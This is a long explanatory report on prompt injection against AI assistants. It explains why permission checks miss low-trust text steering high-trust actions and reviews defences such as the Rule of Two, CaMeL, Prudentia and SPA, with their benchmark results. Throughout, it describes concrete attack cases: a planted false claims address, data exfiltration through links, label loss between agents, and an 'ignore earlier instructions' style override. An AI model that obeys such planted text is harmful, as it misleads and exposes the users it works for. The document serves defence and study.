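In the expenses example, an outsider could publish a page that names the company and gives a false address for its claims form. Few public pages would mention the subject, so the page might rank first. But the attack would work only if the assistant searched the web for something it would normally find in the company's files. If it searched both, it would probably retrieve the finance department's page too. That could defeat the attack, since Zscaler's fake DeBank site fooled no model that could also see the real one.

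The attacker is more likely to succeed with questions that the company's own files don't answer, such as which expenses software to buy or which number to ring about a cancelled flight. They can't target one employee this way, but a single page can mislead users of several assistants at many companies, as Germain's page did with ChatGPT and Google. The false report in ConfusedPilot reached only one company and was linked to a colleague's name, and an administrator could delete it. A company that finds a false page on the public web usually has to ask the website's host or the search engine to remove it.

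## Why permission checks miss these attacks

In the expenses example, the outsider, the employee and the assistant all did only what the company's rules allow. If the company found its assistant giving out a false address for expense claims, it would probably look for someone with access they shouldn't have had, but it would find nobody.

### What a permission check decides

A permission check is a yes-or-no decision about one user $u$, one item $i$ and one operation $o$:

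$$c(u, i, o) \in \{\text{yes}, \text{no}\}$$

Companies use several kinds of permission checks. An access list names the people who may open or edit a file. A role, such as "finance staff", gives the same rights to everyone who holds it. An app scope limits what a connected program can do, for instance letting it read mail but not send it.

AI assistants have made another form of permission check common, in which software limits the assistant's search to what the user may read. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommend this approach. They argue that an agent shouldn't be able to open a record that its user can't open in the normal application. They say a system prompt telling the model to withhold restricted records isn't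 enough, because someone can get the model to ignore it.

Permission checks are good at preventing disclosure. They stop an assistant from showing a junior employee the directors' salaries. But an attacker's email to that employee passes the check, because the employee is allowed to read their own mail.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that permission checks can't stop these attacks has four premises:

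1. A permission check judges each operation separately.
2. The assistant acts with the user's rights.
3. Each operation in the attack is permitted.
4. The harm lies in low-trust text steering a high-trust action, and no single check represents that relationship.

If all four are true, every check can pass while the assistant serves the attacker. The table traces this for the expenses example.

| Step | Who, which item, which operation | Result |
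|---|---|---|
| The outsider emails the employee | Outsider, employee's mailbox, deliver a message | Yes, the mailbox accepts outside mail |
| The software indexes the mailbox | Indexing service, mailbox, read | Yes, the company approved the connection |
| The employee asks about travel claims | Employee, assistant, use | Yes, all staff may use it |
| The software retrieves the finance department's page | Employee, page, read | Yes, all staff may read it |
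| The software retrieves the attacker's email | Employee, email, read | Yes, the employee is the recipient |
| The assistant replies with the false address | Assistant acting for the employee, chat window, write | Yes, answering is its job |
| The employee opens the false form | Employee, outside website, open | Yes, staff may browse the web |

If the assistant had ignored the email and given the finance department's address, the first six rows would be the same. The checks depend only on $u$, $i$ and $o$, which have not changed, so they can't distinguish the correct answer from the false one. The company could stop the attack by blocking all outside mail, but that would also block mail from customers.

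An attacker inside a company can also stay within their permissions. Eve needed no rights over Alice's or Bob's files in ConfusedPilot, and Slack described its members' access to public channels as "intended behavior".

### Testing the premises

Some controls do look at more than one operation. A bank may cap the total an agent can pay out in a day. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unresolved gaps. Such a limit would reduce losses from a series of bad payments, but it counts money or messages without recording whose text prompted them.

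The premise about the user's rights is not always true either. Some agents run under an account of their own that can do more than the user. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the confused deputy by this difference. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and an item, the attack occurs when

$$(\text{user}, \text{item}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{item}) \in R$$

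For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, supplies the list. Making the agent act with the user's rights prevents this and makes the second premise true. It does not help in the expenses example, where the employee is allowed to read everything the assistant reads.

Whether every operation in an attack counts as permitted depends on how detailed the checks are. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes giving an agent a tool from approving each use of it. The paper examines the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but none checks by default the values the model fills in, such as the account that receives a refund.

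Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares those values with a list the operator wrote. In a simulated payment assistant, two cheaper models each tried to send money to the attacker's account in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised calls from an automated attacker that could read the reasons for earlier refusals. The list must come from somewhere the model can't write to, or the text that changes the payment could change the list too.

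So a detailed check can stop some of these attacks, because it no longer permits the operation "pay this account". It works where the operator can list the acceptable values in advance. As Mellafe Zuvic notes, ScopeGate doesn't restrict the text an agent returns to its user, and in the expenses example a sentence in that text does the damage. A company could allow only its own web addresses in answers. That would block the false form, but an attacker could supply a phone number instead.

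### Narrower rights

The usual advice is to give the assistant fewer rights than its user. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend that no single component should have access to sensitive data, exposure to outside text and a way to communicate externally, because planted text could then make it send private data out. They also recommend refusing every tool call that no rule explicitly allows.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefits and drawbacks of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules for the current task. The study ran three times on AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

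| Kind of task | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent | User's tasks completed without Progent | User's tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Email, calendar and files | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Narrowing the agent's permissions barely reduced the useful work it did in banking, but cut it by more than half in workplace chat. With email, calendars and files, the agent completed half as many tasks and was no safer, because the standard attack had never succeeded there even with broader permissions. All the completion figures come from runs in which the agent was under attack.

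Progent uses a language model to write its rules, so the researchers also tried to trick that model into allowing a malicious action by presenting it as a harmless, approved step. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, less often than the ordinary attack. The researchers suspect that the softer wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

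Permission checks can't prevent some harm, however well they work. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't stop a planted document from producing a misleading summary. They also describe tasks that require a system to act on outside text, such as reading an email and adding any meeting it proposes to the calendar. A rule against acting on the email would make that task impossible.

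An assistant with no way to send anything outside the company could still give the employee a false address. The employee would then send the bank details there.

### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy is named after a program that overwrote its owner's billing records. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy (or why capabilities might have been invented)* (1988) describes the incident, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers shared a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler the right to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory, and a customer entered its name as the debugging output file. The operating system allowed the write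 because the compiler had the right to make it, and the billing data was lost.

In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to show which it was using for a particular write. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed authority from more than two sources. The rules for opening a file had already become so complicated that Hardy's last written version contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

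Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references to files that also carry the right to use them. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, presents capabilities as the answer for AI agents too. They help when the user's request identifies the target. If the employee asks the assistant to send a report to a colleague, the software can issue a capability only for that colleague's address, so planted text can't redirect the report.

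Hardy's solution is harder to apply to the model itself. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging output at different points in its code, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model produces its answer from the whole context at once, and no part of the calculation belongs only to the user's request or only to the email. Developers could ask the model to state whose authority it is using, but the attacker's text could influence that statement too. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly describes labels and warnings in the context as useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

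In the expenses example, too, a capability has no wrong file or recipient to exclude. The assistant writes to the right person in the right window, and only the content is false.

Capabilities do not fully prevent confused deputy attacks, even in ordinary programs. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, modelled access control and capabilities in a small programming language. Access control offered no defence against these attacks. Capabilities stopped attacks in which the attacker hands over a reference to the target, as Tymshare's customer did. They did not stop every attack in which the attacker designates the target implicitly, for instance by influencing which of its own files the program chooses. Emailing an AI assistant to influence what it does is close to the second kind of attack. Capabilities could be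 made sufficient only with restrictions that left the language almost useless in practice. Tracking where each value came from gave the same protection with fewer restrictions.

### Biba and Denning

Computer scientists had described attacks of this general kind by the 1970s. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force, considers the harm caused by giving a system false data. Biba compares direct sabotage to a knife attack and indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food. To catch indirect sabotage, a system has to track where information originally came from and how it travelled.

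Biba also explains why rules on reading can't do this job. A database of transport routes might be open to everyone and still be vital in a national emergency, so it needs little protection against reading and a lot against improper changes. He therefore gives each item and each running program an integrity level, separate from its secrecy level. Under one of his policies, the low-water mark, a program $s$ that reads an item $x$ drops to the lower of the two levels:

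$$L_{\text{new}}(s) = \min\{L(s),\, L(x)\}$$

It may then change only items at or below its new level.

Suppose outsiders are at level 1, ordinary staff at level 2 and the finance department at level 3. The assistant starts at level 3 and stays there after reading the finance department's page. When it reads the attacker's email, it drops to level 1 and can no longer write an answer that staff would treat as official. The rule blocks a step that passed the permission checks in the table above.

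The policy would also block much legitimate work. If 30% of retrieved pieces come from outside the company and the software retrieves five independent pieces per question, the chance that at least one is from outside is $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%. Biba admitted that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program could lock itself out of files it needed and have to restart to regain access.

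In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) observed that most access controls govern immediate access to an item but not where its information can flow afterward. Denning's model assigns anything computed from several inputs a security class that combines the classes of those inputs, and allows it to flow only to places that accept the combined class.

Denning also distinguishes explicit flows, which copy a value from one place to another, from implicit flows, in which a value only decides whether some other operation happens. Eve's planted sentence in ConfusedPilot, which told Copilot to cite nothing else, worked similarly to an implicit flow. It kept Alice's figures out of the answer without supplying any of its own, so searching the answer for Eve's sentence would have found nothing.

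A tool can inspect an ordinary program's code to see which inputs affect which outputs. In a language model, any token in the context may affect any part of the answer, so the cautious choice is to give the answer the combined class of everything the model read. A single outside email then lowers the answer's level even if the model ignored it, which is why the 83% is so high.

These models show that the fourth premise needs a limit. For about fifty years, security theory has been able to represent low-trust text steering a high-trust action. The argument applies to the access lists, roles, scopes and filtered searches that companies commonly use, not to every possible check. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say that the work of managing labels has kept flow-control systems out of practical use. Researchers have since built versions for AI agents, such as CaMeL, that label text by its origin.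 But SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from 2026, reports that no mainstream software for running agents has adopted such designs.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping one record of who gave authority to whom and another of where the content came from, and checking both before each tool call. Ordinary permission checks use only the record of authority. A mailbox belongs in both records, because the agent needs authority to read it and it contains text written by other people.

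### Human approval and better models

A person who approves important actions might notice attacks that the checks miss. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise having a person review high-impact actions no matter how confident the system is, and letting low-impact ones run without review when its confidence is high. This makes sense for deleting a database, but answering a question about expenses would count as low-impact under almost any policy, so nobody would review the false address before the employee saw it.

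Approval also fails when the person approving an action sees the same forged evidence as the assistant, as in the tests by Choi and colleagues. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "fraud"* (2026) describes a similar fraud against people. Attackers got into a luxury hotel's reservations inbox with a fake booking request, copied genuine refund requests, and got fraudulent ones approved. The staff couldn't ignore strangers' emails because answering them was their job.

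Narisetty and colleagues add that frequent requests cause approval fatigue. If an assistant asks an employee to approve 50 actions a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, the employee will see a malicious one about once every 200 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

Better models are a more serious answer, since the best ones now resist nearly all the planted instructions in public tests, but not every company uses them. Mellafe Zuvic cites tests on 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. The flagship models attempted the action 18.9% of the time on average, and cheaper models suited to high-volume work did so 60.3% of the time.

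More training against known attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) reports that researchers used two automated tools to attack the small model Qwen3-4B. They then retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They tested both copies against new attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their weakness. The copy trained on the larger set had 19 tasks hijacked in its worst result, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers think the larger set was mostly the same few tricks in different words.

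The PIPETTE system rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

That check would not catch the false address, because the employee asked for an address. A good enough model might notice that a stranger's email contradicts the finance department's page and prefer the page. It would then be judging origin, which the permission checks leave out. But it would sometimes judge wrongly, and it could make the comparison only if the page was also in the context.

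### Whether the weakness is permanent

In an NCSC post of 8 December 2025, David C warns that the weakness may never go away, calling language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Tymshare could repair Hardy's confusable compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can fully repair a language model. He concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

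SQL injection took a long time to control even though parameterised queries were a complete fix. It peaked around 2010, when many websites still lacked protection. Years of data leaks then led to safer default tools, and the attack is now rare in websites. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches, with no equivalent fix.

The post therefore recommends designing a system on the assumption that an attacker can use any tool the model can. It also recommends limiting the model's actions with ordinary, rule-based software, and logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries. It repeats a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is close to Biba's low-water mark and has a similar drawback. According to The Record's *UK intelligence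 warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security group OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

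The disagreement is over whether the problem is inherent to language models or results from how developers build them now. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible, but only for models that represent instructions and data in the same way and don't enforce a separation between them. It compares the problem to buffer overflows, in which data spills into the memory that controls a program. Engineers spent decades limiting the damage from these flaws before containing them with memory-safe programming languages. On this view, a different architecture could contain prompt injection too.

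Some evidence suggests that models can get better at separating instructions from data. *ResumeShield* cites models retrained to keep the two apart as the strongest evidence that separate channels work, though only a developer who can train the model can use this method. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* calls the problem unsolvable at one point, but also says that scientists don't know how much of it is inherent and how much comes from training.

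Another response is to accept that models can be confused and to protect the system around them. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) presents CaMeL as a design of this kind, with boundaries that should hold even if an attacker controls one of the models inside it.

Permanence matters less in the expenses example than in the theft of files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that even if someone managed to separate instructions from data, false data could still affect what an agent does.

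### A human assistant and a forged memo

Suppose the employee's assistant were a person. A memo arrives in the internal mail, on what looks like the finance department's letterhead, with a new address for expense claims. The assistant files the memo and, when the employee asks about travel claims, reads out the new address.

Every permission check passes here as well, because the post room is allowed to deliver the memo and the assistant is allowed to open it and answer questions. Permission checks therefore miss this kind of deception whether or not a computer is involved, and people do fall for it. Schneier on Security describes a caller in the 1990s and 2000s who posed as a police officer and persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

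The comparison fails in other ways. A person sees the memo as an object, separate from the employee's spoken question, and can inspect the paper and signature, while the model receives the memo and the question as one sequence of tokens. The employee could also read the same paper memo the assistant read, but can't see hidden text on a screen.

A person who feels something is wrong can stop and phone the finance department. Schneier on Security calls this an interruption reflex and argues that language models lack it, though it describes the lack as an engineering deficiency. Developers could give an assistant a way to query the department, but the assistant would need some reason to doubt the email before checking.

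The essay also describes a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore earlier instructions and hand over the cash. According to the essay, language models obey such orders, which the worker would refuse. This is no longer true of the strongest models. The forged memo is a better comparison because it contains no order for the reader to refuse.

Companies use rules about sources to protect human assistants from forged memos. A common rule requires staff to phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before changing its bank details. The rule applies even to people with full permission to change the details, because it concerns the source of the new details. To apply it to an AI assistant, the software would have to track which parts of the assistant's context came from the supplier's file and which came from the email requesting the change.

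## Threat models based on where text comes from

A threat model can start with the people who write the text an assistant reads. For each source, the company asks who can write to it, what private data shares a context with it, and what the assistant can do after reading it. For example, anyone with an email address can write to an employee's mailbox, the context also contains whatever the assistant has fetched for the same question, and the assistant can send mail in the employee's name. Ordinary permission records cover the private data and the assistant's actions, but not who can write to the source.

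### Three rules

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison advises users to avoid combining all three. Vendors had quickly fixed almost all the data-theft vulnerabilities that researchers demonstrated in their products, usually by blocking the channel used to send data out, but no vendor can do that for people who connect tools from several makers. A single connector can also have all three features. One for GitHub let an agent read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish that code in proposed changes.

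Under the privilege-drop rule that David C quotes, a model has only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This would prevent more than theft. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not send mail as the employee.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties, lettered A to C:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
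- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for instance by editing or deleting something) or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these within a session, which lasts until the agent restarts with an empty context. If it needs all three, it must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through another reliable check.

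Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real data, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal systems. The web text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send anything out.

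Stored memory weakens the session boundary, because a note the agent saves while browsing can enter a later session in which it has private data and can send mail.

### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose a support assistant reads tickets from strangers and can close any ticket in the queue, but has no access to customer records and can't send anything outside the company. A stranger files a ticket that leads the assistant to close everyone else's.

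| Rule | How it applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Untrusted content, but no private data and no way out | No warning |
| Rule of Two | A and C are present; B depends on whether the queue is a sensitive system | Allowed if it isn't, supervised if it is |
| Privilege drop | A stranger can't close other people's tickets | The assistant can't either while reading the stranger's ticket |

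The trifecta doesn't apply here because it covers only data theft. The Rule of Two was meant to cover other harms too, but Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without B, he said, can therefore change only things that don't matter, for example in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the support assistant has all three properties because customers depend on the queue. A developer who read B as private data alone would let it run unsupervised.

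The privilege-drop rule gives the clearest answer here, but it would also stop the assistant from merging two customers' duplicate tickets, which may be its main job.

### How much human approval helps

The Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. At that rate, an attack that would always succeed without human approval would still succeed about 86% of the time with it. People guarding their own company's files may be more careful.

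The study compared the developers with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. In another test, members of the public tried 6,000 times to extract a secret by email from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed.

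These results raise the question of whether the best agents still need such rules. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Later in August, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. Claude Code downloaded and unpacked an archive, then ran code that inadvertently loaded a malicious file from it. The model never obeyed a planted instruction, so a test limited to prompt injection would miss the attack. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked its command. Rehberger recommends isolating agents that run unattended and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach, which limits the damage whatever the cause.

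### Labels outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce these rules from outside the model, without interpreting the text at all. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the method, which adapts the information-flow models of Biba and Denning:

1. The software labels each piece of text according to its source when it arrives. An integrity label marks it as trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.
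2. When the system derives something new from labelled text, the software combines the labels. Anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted, and only people on every source's list may read it.
3. When the model proposes a tool call, the software checks the labels of the arguments and of the context in which the model chose the call.
4. If the labels don't meet the tool's policy, the software blocks the call or asks the user.

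If $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, the combined label is

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

Two policies cover most tools. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the model chose it in a trusted context and the arguments that matter are trusted. The permitted-flow policy allows the system to send data $d$ to a set of recipients $R$ only if all of them may read it:

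$$R \subseteq \text{readers}(d)$$

Consequential actions, such as deleting a file, must satisfy the trusted-action policy. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two policies.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email a claim, including bank details, to the company's claims address, and the assistant takes that address from the attacker's email. The address keeps its untrusted label when used as the recipient, so the call fails the trusted-action policy. The call also fails the permitted-flow policy, because the attacker isn't on the list of people who may read the bank details. The software stops the message however convincing the attacker's email was, and even if that email contained no instructions. But it would also stop a message to a new supplier whose genuine address arrived by email.

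*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies an unsolved problem in deciding how finely to label a context. Software can label whole messages or tool results, but the model mixes them, so one outside email can make every later action untrusted.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, avoids this by keeping outside text away from the model that plans the work. Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

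A privileged model sees only the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, gives it to a quarantined model that has no tools, gets back an address, and calls the mail tool. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program. The privileged model never sees the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

Willison had proposed separating the two models in 2023, but separation alone doesn't protect the address. Text in the email could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the reminder there. CaMeL therefore attaches a record, called a capability, to each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the record lists the value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a small function checks the arguments and their records and returns "allow" or "deny".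 If Bob's supposed address isn't one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user before sending.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Someone also has to write and maintain its policies, and a mistake in one can let an attack through.

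### Prudentia

Some tasks don't suit a plan that the model writes before reading anything. If the employee asks the assistant to do everything on a list in an email, the planner has to know what's on the list. FIDES, a Microsoft system from 2025, lets the planner open hidden text, but then marks the whole context as untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built Prudentia on top of FIDES in 2026. It gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so the model can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels it as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals. But a mistaken endorsement does more harm than a mistaken approval, because endorsing an attacker's email allows every action that depends on it.

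The researchers measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish with no human approval. They ran these tests without attacks, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, FIDES completed slightly more tasks than Prudentia (75.7% versus 73.2%) but needed almost twice as many approvals on average across the whole benchmark (36.8 versus 19.2).

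The researchers tested attacks on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Across four models, the attacks diverted an undefended agent in 14.6–61.1% of cases. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks suited Prudentia because the user wanted only to comment or vote on a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

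Kolluri and colleagues state that, by design, no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would stop any malicious action the software referred for approval. In Anthropic's study, most people approved a malicious action.

Stronger separation tends to limit agents more when their next step depends on outside text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer of them with any of the tested defences than with none.

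### Where labels get lost

A source label protects a system only if it stays with the text through every copy. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an invoice's details, including an attacker's account number. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The payment matches the user's request, and the account number contains no instruction to detect.

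The SPA system stores each result with its label and shows later planners only a description of what the result is. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time on AgentDojo and 0.2% of the time on a version with linked requests. Enforcing the labels cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0% on the standard version and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked one, mainly because the system rejected plans, many of them legitimate, that used outside data in important actions.

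Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave three cooperating agents CaMeL's protection against planted instructions. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and one record in the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the work both ignored it. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

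The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The last improvement is small because the benchmark's attacks rarely used this route, but an attacker who knew about the route could target it. The fix also lowered task completion, though less for stronger models.

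Documents pose the same problem. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Håkon Måløy in which hidden instructions in a source document made Copilot for Word copy them into the new document it was writing. The new document's listed author would then be a trusted colleague, although a stranger wrote the instructions. Filtering sources by "author-lineage", as Meta advises, would therefore require tracking where the text itself came from.

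A rule can also fail by trusting a source that an attacker controls. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. This prevented an attacker from having Claude put private data into a new address. But Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

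### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Testing defences only against fixed attacks makes them look stronger than they are. In October 2025, fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences that rely on prompts, training, filters or secret text. According to Willison, the researchers bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time by repeatedly adjusting their attacks, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates near zero. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all the defences.

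AgentDojo has a related weakness with newer models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system on AgentDojo's workplace chat tasks. Every model resisted all 105 attacks even with the policies switched off, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies worked.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues set out a stricter test for defences that sit outside the model and control its actions. They treat the system prompt and the user's direct input as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including tool results, stored memory and other agents' output. The attacker controls at least one untrusted source, knows which defence is in place, and can revise the attack, but can't change the model or the software that enforces the rules.

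They tested Progent this way on the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo categories. Their attack on the model that writes Progent's rules did worse on average than the standard attack, though it raised the success rate from 1.9% to 3.7% in banking. In workplace chat, the rate fell from 10.8% to 4.2%. Progent's developers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5–4.2% for their adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. The protected agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

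The researchers describe this as one result from a weak model and one handwritten attack. They didn't optimise the attack automatically or try to cause harm using only actions the rules already allowed. Progent doesn't track where text comes from, so the test provides no direct evidence about CaMeL or Prudentia. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, but they say nobody has yet shown how such defences hold up against a serious adaptive attacker.

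### What origin-based defences leave out

Like other controls on actions, labels don't stop a system from giving a person false information. If the employee asks CaMeL for the claims address, the quarantined model can take the false address from the attacker's email, and the program can display it. This violates no policy, because the employee is allowed to read their own mail. CaMeL's designers exclude this kind of harm, and Meta lists misinformation in an answer among the less serious results that its rule doesn't cover.

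Software that keeps labels could at least print "from an outside email" beside the address. In EchoLeak, Copilot omitted the source because it followed an instruction in the email, but a model couldn't remove a notice that separate software added. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing labels in approval requests and leave the design to future work. An employee might still ignore the notice, as people ignore warnings about outside senders.

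Planted text can also influence a choice among actions that the user has permitted. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that under CaMeL, untrusted data can't add steps to a plan but can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If the employee asks the assistant to book whichever of three hotels has the best reviews, fake reviews can determine which one it books. Under a strict policy, the employee would have to approve the booking, but the request would show an ordinary hotel.

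A pattern of permitted actions can leak data too. If a program opens one harmless page when a private value is high and another when it is low, anyone who can see which page was opened learns whether the value is high or low. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one through error messages.

Finally, these systems trust the user's input, even though it may have come from a "Summarize with AI" button, a link like the one in Reprompt or a stranger's pasted prompt. In each case the software follows its rules correctly, but the label was wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES as deployed treats unlabeled text as trusted, so the same problem occurs when a developer forgets to label untrusted text.

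Kolluri and colleagues also assume that tools are trustworthy, so their threat model excludes instructions in tool descriptions. SPA has an optional mode that hides the descriptions from the planner, but the system then often fails to match the plan to the tools the user has installed.

### The expenses assistant

The table applies the three questions to the expenses assistant. The least-privileged writer is the person with the fewest rights who can still put text in the source. The table assumes that the company labels text by origin. It also assumes that the assistant needs the employee's approval to send mail to anyone who isn't allowed to read the contents, and that it can open only web addresses that the employee typed or a search returned.

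| Source | Least-privileged writer | Authentication | Private data present | Possible actions | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Anyone with the employee's address | None | Other mail and files fetched for the question | Answer; send mail within the limits | False claims address; careless approval |
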